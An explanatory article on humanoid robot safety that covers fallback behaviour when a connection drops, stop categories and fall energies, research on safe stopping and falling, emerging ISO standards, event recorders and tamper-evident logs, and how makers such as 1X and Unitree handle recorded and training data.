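| Return to the charger | The robot has its own map and the way is clear | It has to carry a load past people in the dark |

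A robot can combine these responses. Suppose the connection drops while an operator is using a robot to carry a laundry basket. After half a second, the robot ignores the operator's commands and slows to a halt, though halting a two-legged robot without a fall is harder than this example suggests. Three seconds later, it lowers the basket to the floor and announces that it has lost contact. After a minute, it sits down beside the basket. The maker should include this sequence and its times in the operating conditions so that a buyer can tell if the robot fails to follow them.

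### From a slow minute to a closed company

"What does it do offline?" covers at least four different failures, and a robot can handle one well and another badly.

| Failure | What the owner notices | Usual duration | What has to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow connection | Jerky, late movements during a takeover | Seconds to hours | Speed limit that falls as the delay rises |
| Dead connection | App and operator both gone | Minutes to days | Heartbeat and fallback |
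| Cloud outage | Wi-Fi fine, robot unresponsive or forgetful | Hours | Heartbeat to the server itself, and software on board |
| Closed service | A letter from the maker | Permanent | Ordinary functions without the maker |

During a cloud outage, the home network looks normal, so a robot that checks only its Wi-Fi signal won't detect the outage. The outage may also affect every customer at once, causing a backlog like the one Waymo had.

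The maker of a robot with far simpler duties has already closed. Embodied, a US company unrelated to the Swiss firm behind AIR, made Moxie, a small talking companion for children. In December 2024, the company announced that it was closing after an investment fell through. Moxie relied on cloud servers for its conversations, so it would soon stop working, and some parents had to explain this to a child who was fond of it. The company's engineers later helped produce OpenMoxie, free software that let owners run a replacement server on their own computer. This was a decent solution, but it depended on goodwill and on parents being able to set up a server.

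Neato, which made robot vacuum cleaners, closed in 2023. Its parent company, Vorwerk, had promised about five years of cloud service but switched it off in 2025, after roughly two. Owners lost the app and its schedules, but the machines still cleaned when someone pressed the button, because the cleaning software was on board.

NEO would fall somewhere between the two. If 1X closed, the robot might still open doors and fetch things using its own computer. But Expert Mode depends on 1X's staff and would end the day they left, and by Børnich's account NEO will do most of its work in that mode at first. 1X's pre-order terms contain nothing about closure, and they limit the company's liability to the amount of the deposit. A buyer who pays $20,000 should look in the Terms of Sale for a minimum period of service, a year's notice of closure, and a final update that leaves the robot able to work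 and take orders over the home network. Renting reduces the risk, since a customer can stop paying when the service stops.

### Three cuts a buyer can make

A buyer can check much of this in an afternoon, ideally before the payment becomes non-refundable. The maker should agree to the test and have someone present, and everyone should stay farther from the robot than its height. An empty plastic crate can serve as the load and a cardboard box as the obstacle.

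NEO has 5G as well as Wi-Fi, so unplugging the router may not disconnect it. The robot could switch to the mobile network and appear to pass the test without losing its connection. The tester has to turn off both, or ask the maker for a setting that does. A second round with the router on but its internet cable unplugged is also worth doing, because it imitates a cloud outage.

| Cut the connection while | Pass | Fail |
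|---|---|---|
| The robot walks alone towards the box | It avoids the box and follows its stated fallback | It hits the box, or freezes in mid-stride |
| It has the crate halfway up | It puts the crate down, or holds it steadily for the stated time | It drops the crate, or stays bent over until someone comes |
| An operator walks it towards the box | It ignores the last command within the stated timeout, and the signal light changes | It keeps walking, or the light still shows an operator |

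A phone video and strips of tape on the floor are enough to measure the third result. A robot moving at 1.4 m per second with a 500 ms timeout may travel 0.7 m past the strip where the connection was cut, plus its stopping distance. If it goes 2 m, the stated timeout is probably wrong.

If a robot handles ten connection cuts without failing, that is a good sign but only weak evidence that its fallback is reliable, because a robot that fails one time in four still has about a 6% chance of passing all ten. A robot with no working fallback will fail the test. To learn whether the fallback works 99 times in 100, the buyer needs the maker's records of several hundred cuts, with the software version listed for each.

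The tester should then restore the connection and keep watching the robot. An old command from the operator may still be queued, and a robot that carries it out on reconnecting could cross the room as people approach. The robot should stay where it is and, if the break lasted more than a few seconds, get the owner's permission again before the operator can resume control.

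## What does the robot do when it must stop?

A robot that loses its connection usually has a few seconds to put down its load and sit. It doesn't have that time if a child runs in front of it. Most machines stop in an emergency by cutting power to their motors, but a two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright.

### Three categories of stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories.

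| Category | What the machine does | Fixed arm | Walking humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the motors at once | Brakes clamp the joints | Falls |
| 1 | Stops under control, then cuts power | Slows down, then brakes clamp the joints | Sits down, then switches off |
| 2 | Stops under control and keeps the power on | Holds its position | Stands still and keeps balancing |

A person triggers an emergency stop to avert danger, usually with a red button. The robot's own safety system triggers a protective stop, for example when somebody breaks a light beam at the edge of the robot's work area. The protective stop should handle most dangers, because an emergency stop helps only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button in time. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, therefore treats them as a supplement to other protection.

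ISO 13850 allows only stop categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. Category 0 cuts power immediately, so a humanoid in mid-stride falls. Category 1 cuts power after a controlled stop, which works only if the robot first reaches a position it can hold without power.

A standing humanoid is safe only while its balance software works. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the fail-passive gap. The researchers, who work at Siemens, bring their own robot to a standing halt and tentatively compare this to a category 1 stop. But if the power stays on afterwards, the halt fits the definition of category 2.

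### How fast a humanoid falls, and how hard

A simple model treats the robot as a stiff pole that pivots at the feet, with all its mass 0.9 m above the floor. The further the pole leans, the harder gravity tips it. The lean soon grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, in every interval of

τ = √(h/g) = √(0.9 m ÷ 9.81 m/s²) ≈ 0.3 s.

If the robot starts at rest with a lean of 1 degree, it leans 2.7 degrees after half a second, 14 degrees after one second and 69 degrees after one and a half seconds. It reaches the floor almost immediately after that. A bystander who notices the lean at 14 degrees has about 0.6 seconds to get away.

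A walking robot falls sooner than a standing one because it is already moving. At NEO's walking speed of 1.4 m per second, a stiff robot whose foot stops suddenly while its body keeps moving would hit the floor in about 0.6 seconds. Real joints may also go slack when the power goes off. The robot then crumples, and its centre of mass can drop 0.75 m in as little as 0.4 seconds.

The energy of the fall is the robot's mass times gravity times the drop of its centre of mass. For a robot that weighs 30 kg, as NEO does, that is 30 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.75 m ≈ 220 J, the same as a 15 kg sack dropped from 1.5 m. The table gives the same calculation for the average humanoid in the IEEE group's report and for TALOS, a research robot heavy enough to stand in for a large factory model. *First do not fall* (Anne, Dalin and colleagues, 2022) gives TALOS's height as 1.75 m and its weight as 100 kg.

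| Robot | Mass | Assumed drop | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light home robot | 30 kg | 0.75 m | 220 J |
| Average humanoid | 66 kg | 0.75 m | 490 J |
| TALOS | 100 kg | 0.80 m | 785 J |

For the 30 kg robot, walking adds only about 30 J to these figures, but running at NEO's advertised 6.2 m per second adds 577 J.

None of this directly predicts injuries, because a padded torso landing on a leg does far less damage than a hard elbow landing on a head. A buyer can't judge the harm from the contact limits for collaborative robots either. Prather and Keller point out that those limits apply to single arms on a stable base, and that nobody knows the equivalent limits for humanoids.

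*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) gives a rough idea of what goes wrong around humanoids. It sorts 126 events from research papers, industrial demonstrations and online videos into 12 types. The most common was falling onto a person, with 18 events. These counts are not accident statistics, because nobody knows how many uneventful hours the sources left out, and people are more likely to post a video of a fall than of an uneventful shift.

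### Stopping on two feet

Ding and colleagues tested a standing halt on Unitree's G1, which carried a one-inch cube between two stations in a 3 by 1.5 m cell. A light curtain (a row of light beams) guarded the open side.

The curtain took 11 milliseconds to detect a person, the safety controller needed at most another 50, and the wireless message normally arrived within 39. The robot then took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case total at about 1.1 seconds, but this seems to assume a normal wireless delay. With the longest delay their system tolerates, 192 milliseconds, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds.

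That time determines where the curtain has to go. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning such devices, uses a walking speed of 1.6 m per second, at which a person covers about 2 m in 1.3 seconds. The curtain therefore has to be at least 2 m from the danger, which is more than the cell's shorter side. If the robot may be walking towards the person, the distance has to be larger.

The stopping time depends on where the robot is in its step. With both feet on the floor it can slow down quickly, but with one foot in the air it has to finish the step first. Braking too hard can knock the robot over. If a maker states a single stopping time, it should be the longest one, measured with one foot in the air and the heaviest permitted load.

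Ding and colleagues also cut the robot's connection 12 times, using four methods, and it stopped without losing its balance every time. This is encouraging, but 12 successes in 12 trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. The team left a full reliability test for later.

### When trying to stop makes things worse

A humanoid cannot stop without falling when it is moving at some speeds or is in some postures. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) defines the "safe-stoppable envelope" as the set of states from which the robot can still reach a stable position. The robot should always stay inside that envelope because somebody may press the stop button at any moment.

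Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, measured the envelope of states from which a simulated G1 can stop without falling. Their system, Safe-Stop, has a learned stopping policy and two networks that estimate whether a stop will succeed. The researchers started the robot in 179,650 postures and movements taken from recordings of people, and it stopped without falling in 96.4% of them. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 m per second and dropped between 2 and 3 m per second. A maker could use such a result to set a speed limit. A robot that can run at three times that limit should run that fast only where it could not fall on anyone.

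Safe-Stop attempts a stop only if both networks have rated it feasible in each of the last five readings, which cover about a tenth of a second. Otherwise it puts the joints into damping mode, in which they resist movement but no longer hold the robot up, and the robot sinks to the floor. In a test of 16,161 simulated stops, 797 would have ended in a fall, and Safe-Stop wrongly allowed 31 of those.

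But Safe-Stop also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded. If the robot had always tried to stop, it would have fallen 797 times. With Safe-Stop it would have fallen 2,288 times, nearly three times as often, although almost all of those falls would have been deliberate. This is safer for a bystander only if the deliberate falls are much gentler.

Long and colleagues also triggered stops on a real G1 at the riskiest moment of five movements, 30 times each. The robot failed one to three times in each of the three easiest and 28 times in the hardest. For the remaining movement, the paper gives conflicting figures of one failure in 30 and a 50% failure rate. The test is weak confirmation because the researchers didn't record the robot's posture and instead inferred falls from the readings of the networks they were testing.

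### Falling on purpose

If a fall is unavoidable, the robot can still influence how it lands. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one network to recognise an unavoidable fall and a second to control the robot on the way down. The first gives about 0.4 seconds of warning. In that time the robot pulls in its legs to lower its pelvis, turns its torso towards the floor and keeps its head and hands clear.

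In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the average peak contact force was as follows.

| What the robot does as it falls | Peak force |
|---|---|
| Keeps trying to walk | 4,036 N |
| Switches to damping mode | 3,138 N |
| Uses SafeFall | 1,279 N |

The 68.3% reduction in force compares SafeFall with a robot that keeps trying to walk. Damping mode alone reduces the force by only 22%, which does little to make up for falling nearly three times as often. Safe-Stop would be far more attractive if it had a better way of falling, and Long and colleagues designed it so that a maker could add one.

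The gain was smaller on a real G1, where Meng and colleagues measured a peak impulse (force added up over a tenth of a second) 22.1% lower than in damping mode. The drop in simulation was 18%, so the real test supports the simulated result for impulse, but not the headline figure for force.

Each false alarm makes a stable robot drop to the floor. The detector misjudged 0.06% of stable states. At 50 checks a second, that would be 108 false alarms an hour under the test conditions, in which the researchers pushed and tripped the robot. Ordinary walking is much easier, and the real robot had no false alarms when the researchers pushed it gently. A buyer should still ask for the number of false alarms per hour of normal work.

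SafeFall also protects only the robot, and nothing in its training discouraged the robot from hitting a bystander as it fell. The training penalised blows to the robot's head and hands 2,000 times as heavily as blows to its torso, because cameras and fingers are expensive to replace.

Going limp looks like the worst option. In tests on a G1 described in *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), leaving the motors without torque produced the highest accelerations and joint forces of the methods compared. A category 0 stop does roughly the same thing to the motors of a robot without brakes.

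Padding works without software or power. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026), a humanoid with soft protectors learned to land on them and fell repeatedly without structural damage. Padding should also help bystanders, though a 66 kg robot can still pin someone down. Anne and colleagues tried to prevent the fall by having a damaged robot put a hand on the nearest wall. In simulation, the TALOS robot avoided more than 75% of the falls that this method could have prevented, but someone may be standing between the robot and the wall.

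### Grading the response to a fault

The IEEE group's example features include a scale for what a robot does after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power.

| Level | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | The robot immediately cuts power to all components |
| 1 | Brakes, powered or unpowered, take the energy out of its movement |
| 2 | The robot curls up to endanger a smaller area and cover pinch points, whatever is around it |
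| 3 | The robot looks at its surroundings, then plans and carries out a quick move to a safe state that deals with the original hazard |
| 3-1 | As level 3, with enough reserve power in the joints to do this after the main supply fails |
| 4 | The robot always moves and stands so that a failed part or a loss of power will not endanger anyone nearby |

Level 1 isn't clearly safer than level 0 for a humanoid. Prather and Keller warn that a robot with every joint braked can still topple, and a rigid robot reaches further across the floor when it falls than one that folds at the knees.

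Prather and Keller grade a robot by the best response it can make, which could mislead a buyer. A level 3 robot needs its cameras, computer and battery to plan a safe move. If the battery connector comes loose, the same robot may drop to level 0. The grade profile should therefore give separate levels for a pressed button, a software crash, a failed motor and a dead battery.

Reaching level 4 depends on the place as well as the robot. A robot can lean slightly away from one person, but not from people on both sides of a narrow corridor. A robot that works sitting down or on a wide, wheeled base could reach level 4 much more easily.

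When the robot has more time, it can follow LEA's fallback sequence, which Eide and Holt require after any exception: secure the load, announce, withdraw, notify and wait. This sequence suits a robot that finds a locked door while carrying soup. An emergency stop should override it, because if the robot has trapped someone's arm against a table, tightening its grip or walking away may injure them further. Under LEA, a near miss or a minor injury suspends the robot's permission for that task, and an injury that needs treatment revokes it.

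### How reliable a stop has to be

ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions such as a protective stop by performance level, from a to e. The level depends largely on how often the function may fail dangerously.

| Performance level | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|
| a | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 100,000 to about 330,000 hours |
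| c | About 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| e | More than 10 million hours |

Engineers work out a safety function's performance level from how long the parts last, whether a second channel takes over if the first fails, what share of dangerous faults the system detects, and whether a single cause could disable both channels. According to Prather and Keller, the riskiest safety functions of industrial robots typically need level d.

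Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens example of a conventional emergency stop in which a button, a safety controller and two power switches together fail dangerously about once in 136 million hours. The switches are easy to assess because they only cut the power. In a humanoid, balance software takes their place, and nobody has established its failure rate. A maker can therefore truthfully advertise a button rated at performance level e even if the robot's stop function as a whole has no performance level.

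Testing alone is unlikely to fill the gap. Suppose the robot makes one protective stop per eight-hour shift. To match level d, it could fail in at most 1 of 125,000 stops, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about 375,000 stops without a failure. Safe-Stop failed in about 1 of 28 simulated stops, though many of those began from movements far more difficult than those in warehouse work. The conversion is rough, because performance levels were designed for equipment faults. Prather and Keller note that a humanoid can fall without any fault, for example on a slippery floor, so it also needs success rates for specific situations.

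A learned policy should never be the only thing that carries out a stop. It contains no rule an inspector could check, and it may share a computer, sensors and battery with whatever has just failed. If the computer running the policy freezes, the policy cannot stop the robot.

Balancing on two legs requires complex software, so the learned policy can't be left out. But it can make the first attempt to stop the robot, with simpler equipment as a backup. A separate safety controller could cap the walking speed, check that the robot stops moving within a second, and switch the joints to damping if it doesn't. Because that backup also ends in a fall, people have to stay out of reach or the robot has to be light and soft enough to land on them without serious harm. Ding and colleagues likewise recommend a speed at which the robot can still recover, and physical protection in case the balance software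 fails.

### The standard under development

In 2025, Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of Agility, told an industry conference that humanoids lacked even a basic red-button stop, according to Tech Briefs (2025). An Agility employee also leads the project for ISO 25785-1, the standard meant to fill this gap.

It covers industrial mobile robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced. In its proposal, ISO explained that the standard for driverless trucks excludes such robots, the one for industrial robots doesn't deal with the risks of moving around, and the one for personal care robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

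ISO 25785-1 applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It doesn't apply to homes, medical robots, or robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. It also doesn't cover hazards from loads such as acid or molten metal. A second part will cover how a site integrates the robot into its work.

ISO lists ISO 25785-1 as a committee draft at stage 30.20, which means the committee's members are commenting on it. Eide and Holt still described it as a draft in September 2026. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. If the work stays on schedule, the standard would be published around mid-2028. Until then, no maker can truthfully claim that its robot meets the finished standard.

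Home buyers can expect less from standards. ISO 13482, for personal care robots, requires makers to minimise instability, but the stability tests it refers to are for wheelchairs, which don't balance themselves. ISO (2024) has drafted a revision for service robots, but it was still listed as unpublished.

### Loads, stairs and a low battery

A load changes how a robot can stop. If a 30 kg robot holds an 8 kg bag 35 cm in front of its body, the combined centre of mass moves about 7 cm forward, so the robot leans back to compensate. If it then drops the bag, it is leaning too far back and may topple. A gripper that locks without power keeps hold of the bag, but the robot may still fall with it. The maker should state for each type of load whether the robot holds it, lowers it or lets go. For a patient or a pan of hot oil, all three may be unsafe, and the robot shouldn't take on the job.

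Stopping on stairs is more dangerous than stopping on a flat floor. A 30 kg robot that falls down a flight 2.5 m high releases about 960 J, more than four times as much as in a fall on a flat floor. A robot on stairs also has nowhere to sit. Meng and colleagues state that SafeFall can't adequately handle stairs or ledges. Unless the maker has tested stops on stairs, the operating conditions should exclude stairs, or nobody should be below the robot while it climbs.

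A low battery is the easiest problem to avoid because it gives plenty of warning. The robot should refuse a job it can't finish with power to spare, and sit down before the battery runs out. For a sudden loss of power, the robot needs the reserve described in level 3-1, which can be small. If sitting down takes five seconds at 500 watts, the robot needs 0.7 watt-hours, about a twentieth of what a phone battery holds. The reserve must also deliver that power instantly, and by a separate route so that one broken cable can't disable both supplies.

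### Who can press stop, and who may restart the robot

A stop button on the robot's back is badly placed, because anyone who presses it is standing where the robot may fall. Prather and Keller suggest, as an example only, a safety zone with a radius equal to the robot's height, extended in the direction the robot is moving. At least one stop control should be outside that zone. A patient needs one within reach of the bed, and a wheelchair user needs one at a suitable height. A phone app is too slow, since the owner has to find and unlock the phone first. A wireless button is better, provided the robot also stops safely if the button's battery dies.

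The buyer should also ask how to free someone trapped under the robot. Pressing stop may lock the joints and keep the person trapped, so there should be a way to release the joints by hand. Staff also need to know whether one person can lift the robot.

Releasing the button must not set the robot moving again. In Ding and colleagues' system, someone has to clear the area or release the button, then confirm on a separate control panel that work may resume. This rule is sound for a home too. Wen's collection includes six mishaps during stops or restarts, and the typical warning signs were a late stop, a restart that overshot and bad timing between person and robot.

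The person who restarts the robot should be able to see all of it and the floor around it. In a warehouse this means a trained worker, in a hospital a staff member who has checked on the patient, and at home an adult. A remote operator should not restart the robot alone, because its cameras may not show a child sitting behind its legs. After a fall, someone also has to inspect the robot before it walks again, since a bent ankle or a shifted sensor could make it fall again.

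## What does the robot record, and who can see it?

When a humanoid falls on someone, the people in the room may not know whether it was working alone, waiting for an answer or following a remote operator. The robot's records may be the only way to find out. Driverless cars raise the same problem, and SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) points out that the driving system could be the only source of information about a crash.

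### Incident records and training data

An event recorder is a protected log of what the robot sensed, decided and did around an incident, and of who was in control. Training data is the footage, sound and movement that the maker keeps to improve its control policies. Both can come from the same cameras and joints, and makers don't always separate them. According to TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, 1X states in its FAQ that data from real tasks improves both NEO's capabilities and its safety. Such training may well make future robots safer, but it won't help a family find out why their own robot fell.

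An investigator looking into a robot's fall needs records of the few minutes around it, with exact times and proof that nobody has edited them, while a training engineer needs records of many hours of ordinary chores. *Data Standards for Humanoid Robotics* (2026) describes the useful unit of training data as an episode in which a robot body acts in a physical scene, with a task, a trace of its movements and an outcome. Training data for folding laundry may therefore include scenes from somebody's bedroom.

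A household may want a better event recorder and less data collected for training. Engineers want to record everything. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls for recording the sensors, the controller and the robot's posture over a whole run, ideally without any loss of quality. That is reasonable in a laboratory, where everyone present works on the robot.

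### What the existing recorders leave out

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft flight recorder, which they named the ethical black box. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) noted that researchers still had to settle what it should record, how often, over what period and how private the data should be.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes a draft open standard for what a robot should record. It has fields for motor commands and the positions the motors actually reached, sensor readings, sound, camera images, the user's commands, the Wi-Fi signal, and each decision with its reason. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does.

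The draft suits small, slow robots better than humanoids. Its default is to record joint positions every two seconds and a camera image every ten. A walking humanoid can fall to the floor in 0.6 seconds, so the whole fall could happen between two records. Nearly every field about the robot's behaviour is also optional, and the draft has no field for who was in control.

The draft's example log contains an error, presumably a typing slip, that shows why the times matter. A "Halt" command and a later "Run" command have the same time, 08:40:27.1, although the record just before "Run" is stamped 08:40:38. If a real log had this error, an investigator would have to work out whether somebody restarted the robot before or after an injury.

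IEEE 7001, a transparency standard approved in 2021, sets separate levels from 0 to 5 for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and legal experts. A robot can rate well for one group and badly for another. For example, it might answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?" but keep no log that an investigator could use. If a language model composes that answer after the event, the answer may sound plausible but have little connection to what caused the robot's action.

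The rules for cars require a record of when the automated system was in control, which the black box lacks. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's input. The car must log each time the system switches on or off, each request for the driver to take over, and each emergency manoeuvre, detected collision and severe failure. Each entry needs a date and time, the software version and, where relevant, a reason, such as the driver switching the system off or grabbing the wheel.

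Regulation 157 allows the clock to be wrong by up to a second, which is too much for a humanoid. Suppose a robot loses contact with its operator, takes back control half a second later and then falls. With a one-second error, the log could show that the operator was in control when the fall began, even though the robot was.

### An event recorder, field by field

The table shows the fields a humanoid's recorder needs. The example is an imaginary entry for the moment when that robot takes back control.

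| Field | What it should contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Date and time to the millisecond, synchronised with the operator's station and the approval app | 14:03:07.920 |
| Software | Versions of the program and the learned model | Program 4.2, model 118 |
| Control mode | Alone, awaiting approval or remote person, with the reason for any change | Remote person (session 52) to alone, connection lost |
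| Connection | Delay and time since the operator's last message | 500 ms since last message |
| Sensor summary | Speed, lean, load and nearest person | 0.9 m/s, 3 degrees, 6 kg, nobody within 2 m |
| Chosen action | The command and what the motors did | Slow to a halt, left foot in the air |
| Approvals | The request, the answer, who gave it and when it expires | Carry basket, owner said yes, until 14:30 |
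| Stops | The type, what triggered it and how long the robot took to stop | None |

The switch that selects whose commands reach the motors should record the control mode in the log. If the operator's software reports the mode instead and then crashes, the log could still show an operator in control after that person has gone.

The chosen action is the hardest field to fill, because a learned policy doesn't follow a rule that it can log, such as "obstacle detected", as a traditional program does. The recorder can instead keep the model version and the exact images the model received, so that an expert can rerun the model on them. The expert can also edit an image, for instance by removing a wet patch, to see whether the robot would have stepped elsewhere. Compressed video may not reproduce the original decision, so the robot should save some uncompressed images as well.

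*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which deals with software agents, recommends logging the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters. In a humanoid, such a log would show whether the policy commanded a dangerous speed and whether the separate speed limiter blocked it.

### Why ten minutes is a sensible default

Video takes up most of the space. Two cameras at 5 Mbit/s each produce 10 Mbit/s, or 1.25 MB/s. If 60 joints each log three 4-byte values (such as position, speed and torque) 500 times a second, they add

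60 × 3 × 4 bytes × 500 per second = 360,000 bytes/s = 0.36 MB/s.

| Period | Data at 1.61 MB/s |
|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 0.97 GB |
| Eight hours | 46 GB |
| Eight hours, 10,000 robots | 460 TB |

One robot could easily store this video, since a 1 TB drive holds about 21 eight-hour shifts, but uploading one shift at 10 Mbit/s takes more than ten hours. Privacy is a better reason not to keep it all, because 46 GB of video is a fairly complete record of a family's day.

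A thousand written entries a day like the one in the table, at 500 bytes each, take up only about 180 MB a year. The robot can therefore keep its entries for a year, while keeping its video and joint data for only ten minutes and continuously overwriting the oldest part. When an incident occurs, the robot locks those ten minutes so that nothing can overwrite them. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes a similar division in UN guidance for automated cars, with time-stamped events recorded throughout and detailed data recorded around triggers such as collisions.

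The draft by Winfield and colleagues overwrites the oldest record when the memory is full. With a ten-minute memory, a robot that fell and lay on the floor with its power on would erase the record of its fall in ten minutes. Any stop, fall, hard contact or lost connection during a takeover should therefore lock the recording. People in the room also need a button to lock it, because the robot may not notice that it has bruised someone's wrist. If the harm appears hours later, as with a wrong pill, the video will be gone, but the entries will still show what the robot fetched and who approved it.

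Regulation 157 also requires the data to survive a crash and remain readable without the car's main power. A humanoid's data should likewise survive a fall down the stairs that knocks the battery loose.

CLEPA, which represents car suppliers, argues in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that excessive data retention inflates storage costs and complicates vehicles. Suppliers have an interest in fewer requirements, but they are right about excessive retention, and a short locked recording would meet most of their objection.

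A stronger objection is that recorders give attackers another place to steal data from. The policy paper *Embodied AI* (2025) warns of this risk, though it also calls for black boxes that cover the minutes before an accident. Copies that leave the home can omit some of the recorded data. Under Regulation 157, a country can require some retrieved crash data to show time as seconds before the crash instead of the date and time, and to leave out anything that identifies the owner.

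### Who holds the log after an injury

If the only copy of the log is on the maker's servers, the injured person has to get it from a company that may have to pay damages. The company could withhold the log, release only the parts that favour it, or delete it under its normal retention rules before anyone asks for it.

A car crash shows how access to recorded data can go wrong. In 2019, a Tesla with its Autopilot system on crashed in Florida and killed Naibel Benavides Leon. The car uploaded its crash data to Tesla and deleted its own copy. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that Tesla told the family's lawyers it couldn't find the data, and that a hacker working for the lawyers then recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla later found the data on its own servers and denied deliberately hiding it.

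Signed copies make a log much harder to alter unnoticed. For each entry, the recorder calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the entry. The calculation includes the previous entry's hash, so an edit to one entry also changes every later hash. A chip in the recorder then signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

However, the maker built the chip and may have a copy of the key. If so, it could rewrite the whole chain and sign it again. To make such a rewrite detectable, the robot can send its latest hash every hour to the owner's phone and to an independent escrow service. At 32 bytes each, the hashes come to 768 bytes a day and disclose nothing about the home. If the maker later produces a different log, its hashes won't match the ones already sent. The draft by Winfield and colleagues uses a simpler checksum,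 which detects accidental damage, but a forger could recalculate it.

A hash can prove that part of the log is missing but can't restore the missing part. After an incident, the robot should therefore give the owner a full copy of the locked recording and send an encrypted copy to the escrow service. The service should not be able to open its copy without, for example, the owner's key or a court order.

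A false entry can also carry a valid signature, for example if the software wrote "alone" while an operator was steering. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes certified records that also help assign responsibility among several parties. For a buyer, the certified record seems more useful than the help with assigning responsibility, since people can agree on what happened and still dispute who should pay.

Owners also need a way to read the log. The UN adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, and WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that they require recorded data to be available for oversight. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the data must be retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard, and the vehicle's display must show when the automated system was switched on and off.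 A humanoid's app could similarly show when each remote takeover started and ended, and let the owner export the list without asking the maker.

### What the maker keeps for training

According to Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores*, Bernt Børnich of 1X told the Wall Street Journal why the company wants footage: "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better." In its FAQ, 1X promises not to build a profile of the owner or sell the data, and says owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO.

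The promise is welcome but vague. Meta's terms for its smart glasses, which also have cameras and microphones, are more specific. The table compares 1X's FAQ and website policy with Meta's *AI Glasses Legal*, which covers voice recordings from the glasses.

| Question | 1X | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company use the data to improve its products? | Yes, data from real tasks | Yes, voice recordings and transcripts |
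| What can the owner do? | Opt out | Delete recordings early in the app |
| How long does the company keep the data? | No fixed period | Up to one year, or 90 days after it detects an accidental recording |
| What does deletion change? | Not specified for robot footage | Meta stops using the recording to improve products |

Meta's terms are clearer, but not necessarily better for the people recorded. Meta can keep voice recordings for a year, which is a long time, and may keep accidental recordings for months.

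1X's website policy covers visitors' data, not robot footage, but two of its clauses would matter if the robot's contract included them. One lets the company consider its business interests when deciding how long to keep data. The other lets it transfer data to a new owner in a merger or bankruptcy, so a promise not to sell data would offer little protection if the whole company were sold.

A buyer should ask about video, sound and movement separately, because a family may be happy to share how the robot moves its arms but not what is on the kitchen table. They should also ask whether the opt-out covers Expert Mode sessions, and whether NEO still gets remote help after the owner opts out. Recordings of a factory's workflow may contain trade secrets, so its contract should specify whether the recordings are used to train only its own robots or also those of its competitors.

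The owner's consent doesn't cover guests, carers and children. 1X promises to blur people in the operator's live view, but the stored recording may still show them, and people who label training images may see it. In 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that contract workers had posted images online from test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaners, including one of a woman on the toilet. iRobot replied that the people who took the test robots home had agreed to the recording. A humanoid has cameras at adult eye height, so it needs a light that shows when it is recording and an easy way to switch off training uploads when visitors come.

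### Why deletion doesn't undo training

Training uses a recording to adjust the constants in the network. Deleting the file afterwards leaves those constants as they are.

A very simple model might use the average of 1,000 recorded grip forces. If the average is 10 newtons and one family's recording was 14, the model still uses 10 after the maker deletes that recording. The maker could correct the average to 9.996 by removing the family's share. The maker can't correct a neural network this way, because the recordings are mixed together in millions of constants and each adjustment during training depends on all the earlier ones.

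The reliable way to remove a recording's influence from a model is to retrain the model from a point before it used the recording, which is expensive. Researchers are working on cheaper methods, called machine unlearning, but it is difficult to prove that these remove everything. Copies of the old model may also be running in thousands of other robots. Meta's promise to stop using deleted recordings therefore covers only future training. Owners who object to training should opt out before the robot's first day at home, and the safest default would be not to train on their recordings until they agree.

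### Unitree's unannounced reports

Written terms are of little use if the robot sends data that they don't mention. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, September 2025) reports that Unitree's G1 humanoid sent sensor and status data to remote servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), a longer account of the research, adds that the connections began within seconds of start-up and went to servers in China.

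The researchers believe this breaks EU data protection law, but that is their interpretation, not a court ruling. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, a robot security company, and the paper recommends AI-based defences of a kind the company develops. The finding still deserves weight because the researchers captured the robot's actual traffic. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) also mentions repeated transfers of sound, but it is a survey that restates earlier research, so it doesn't independently confirm the finding.

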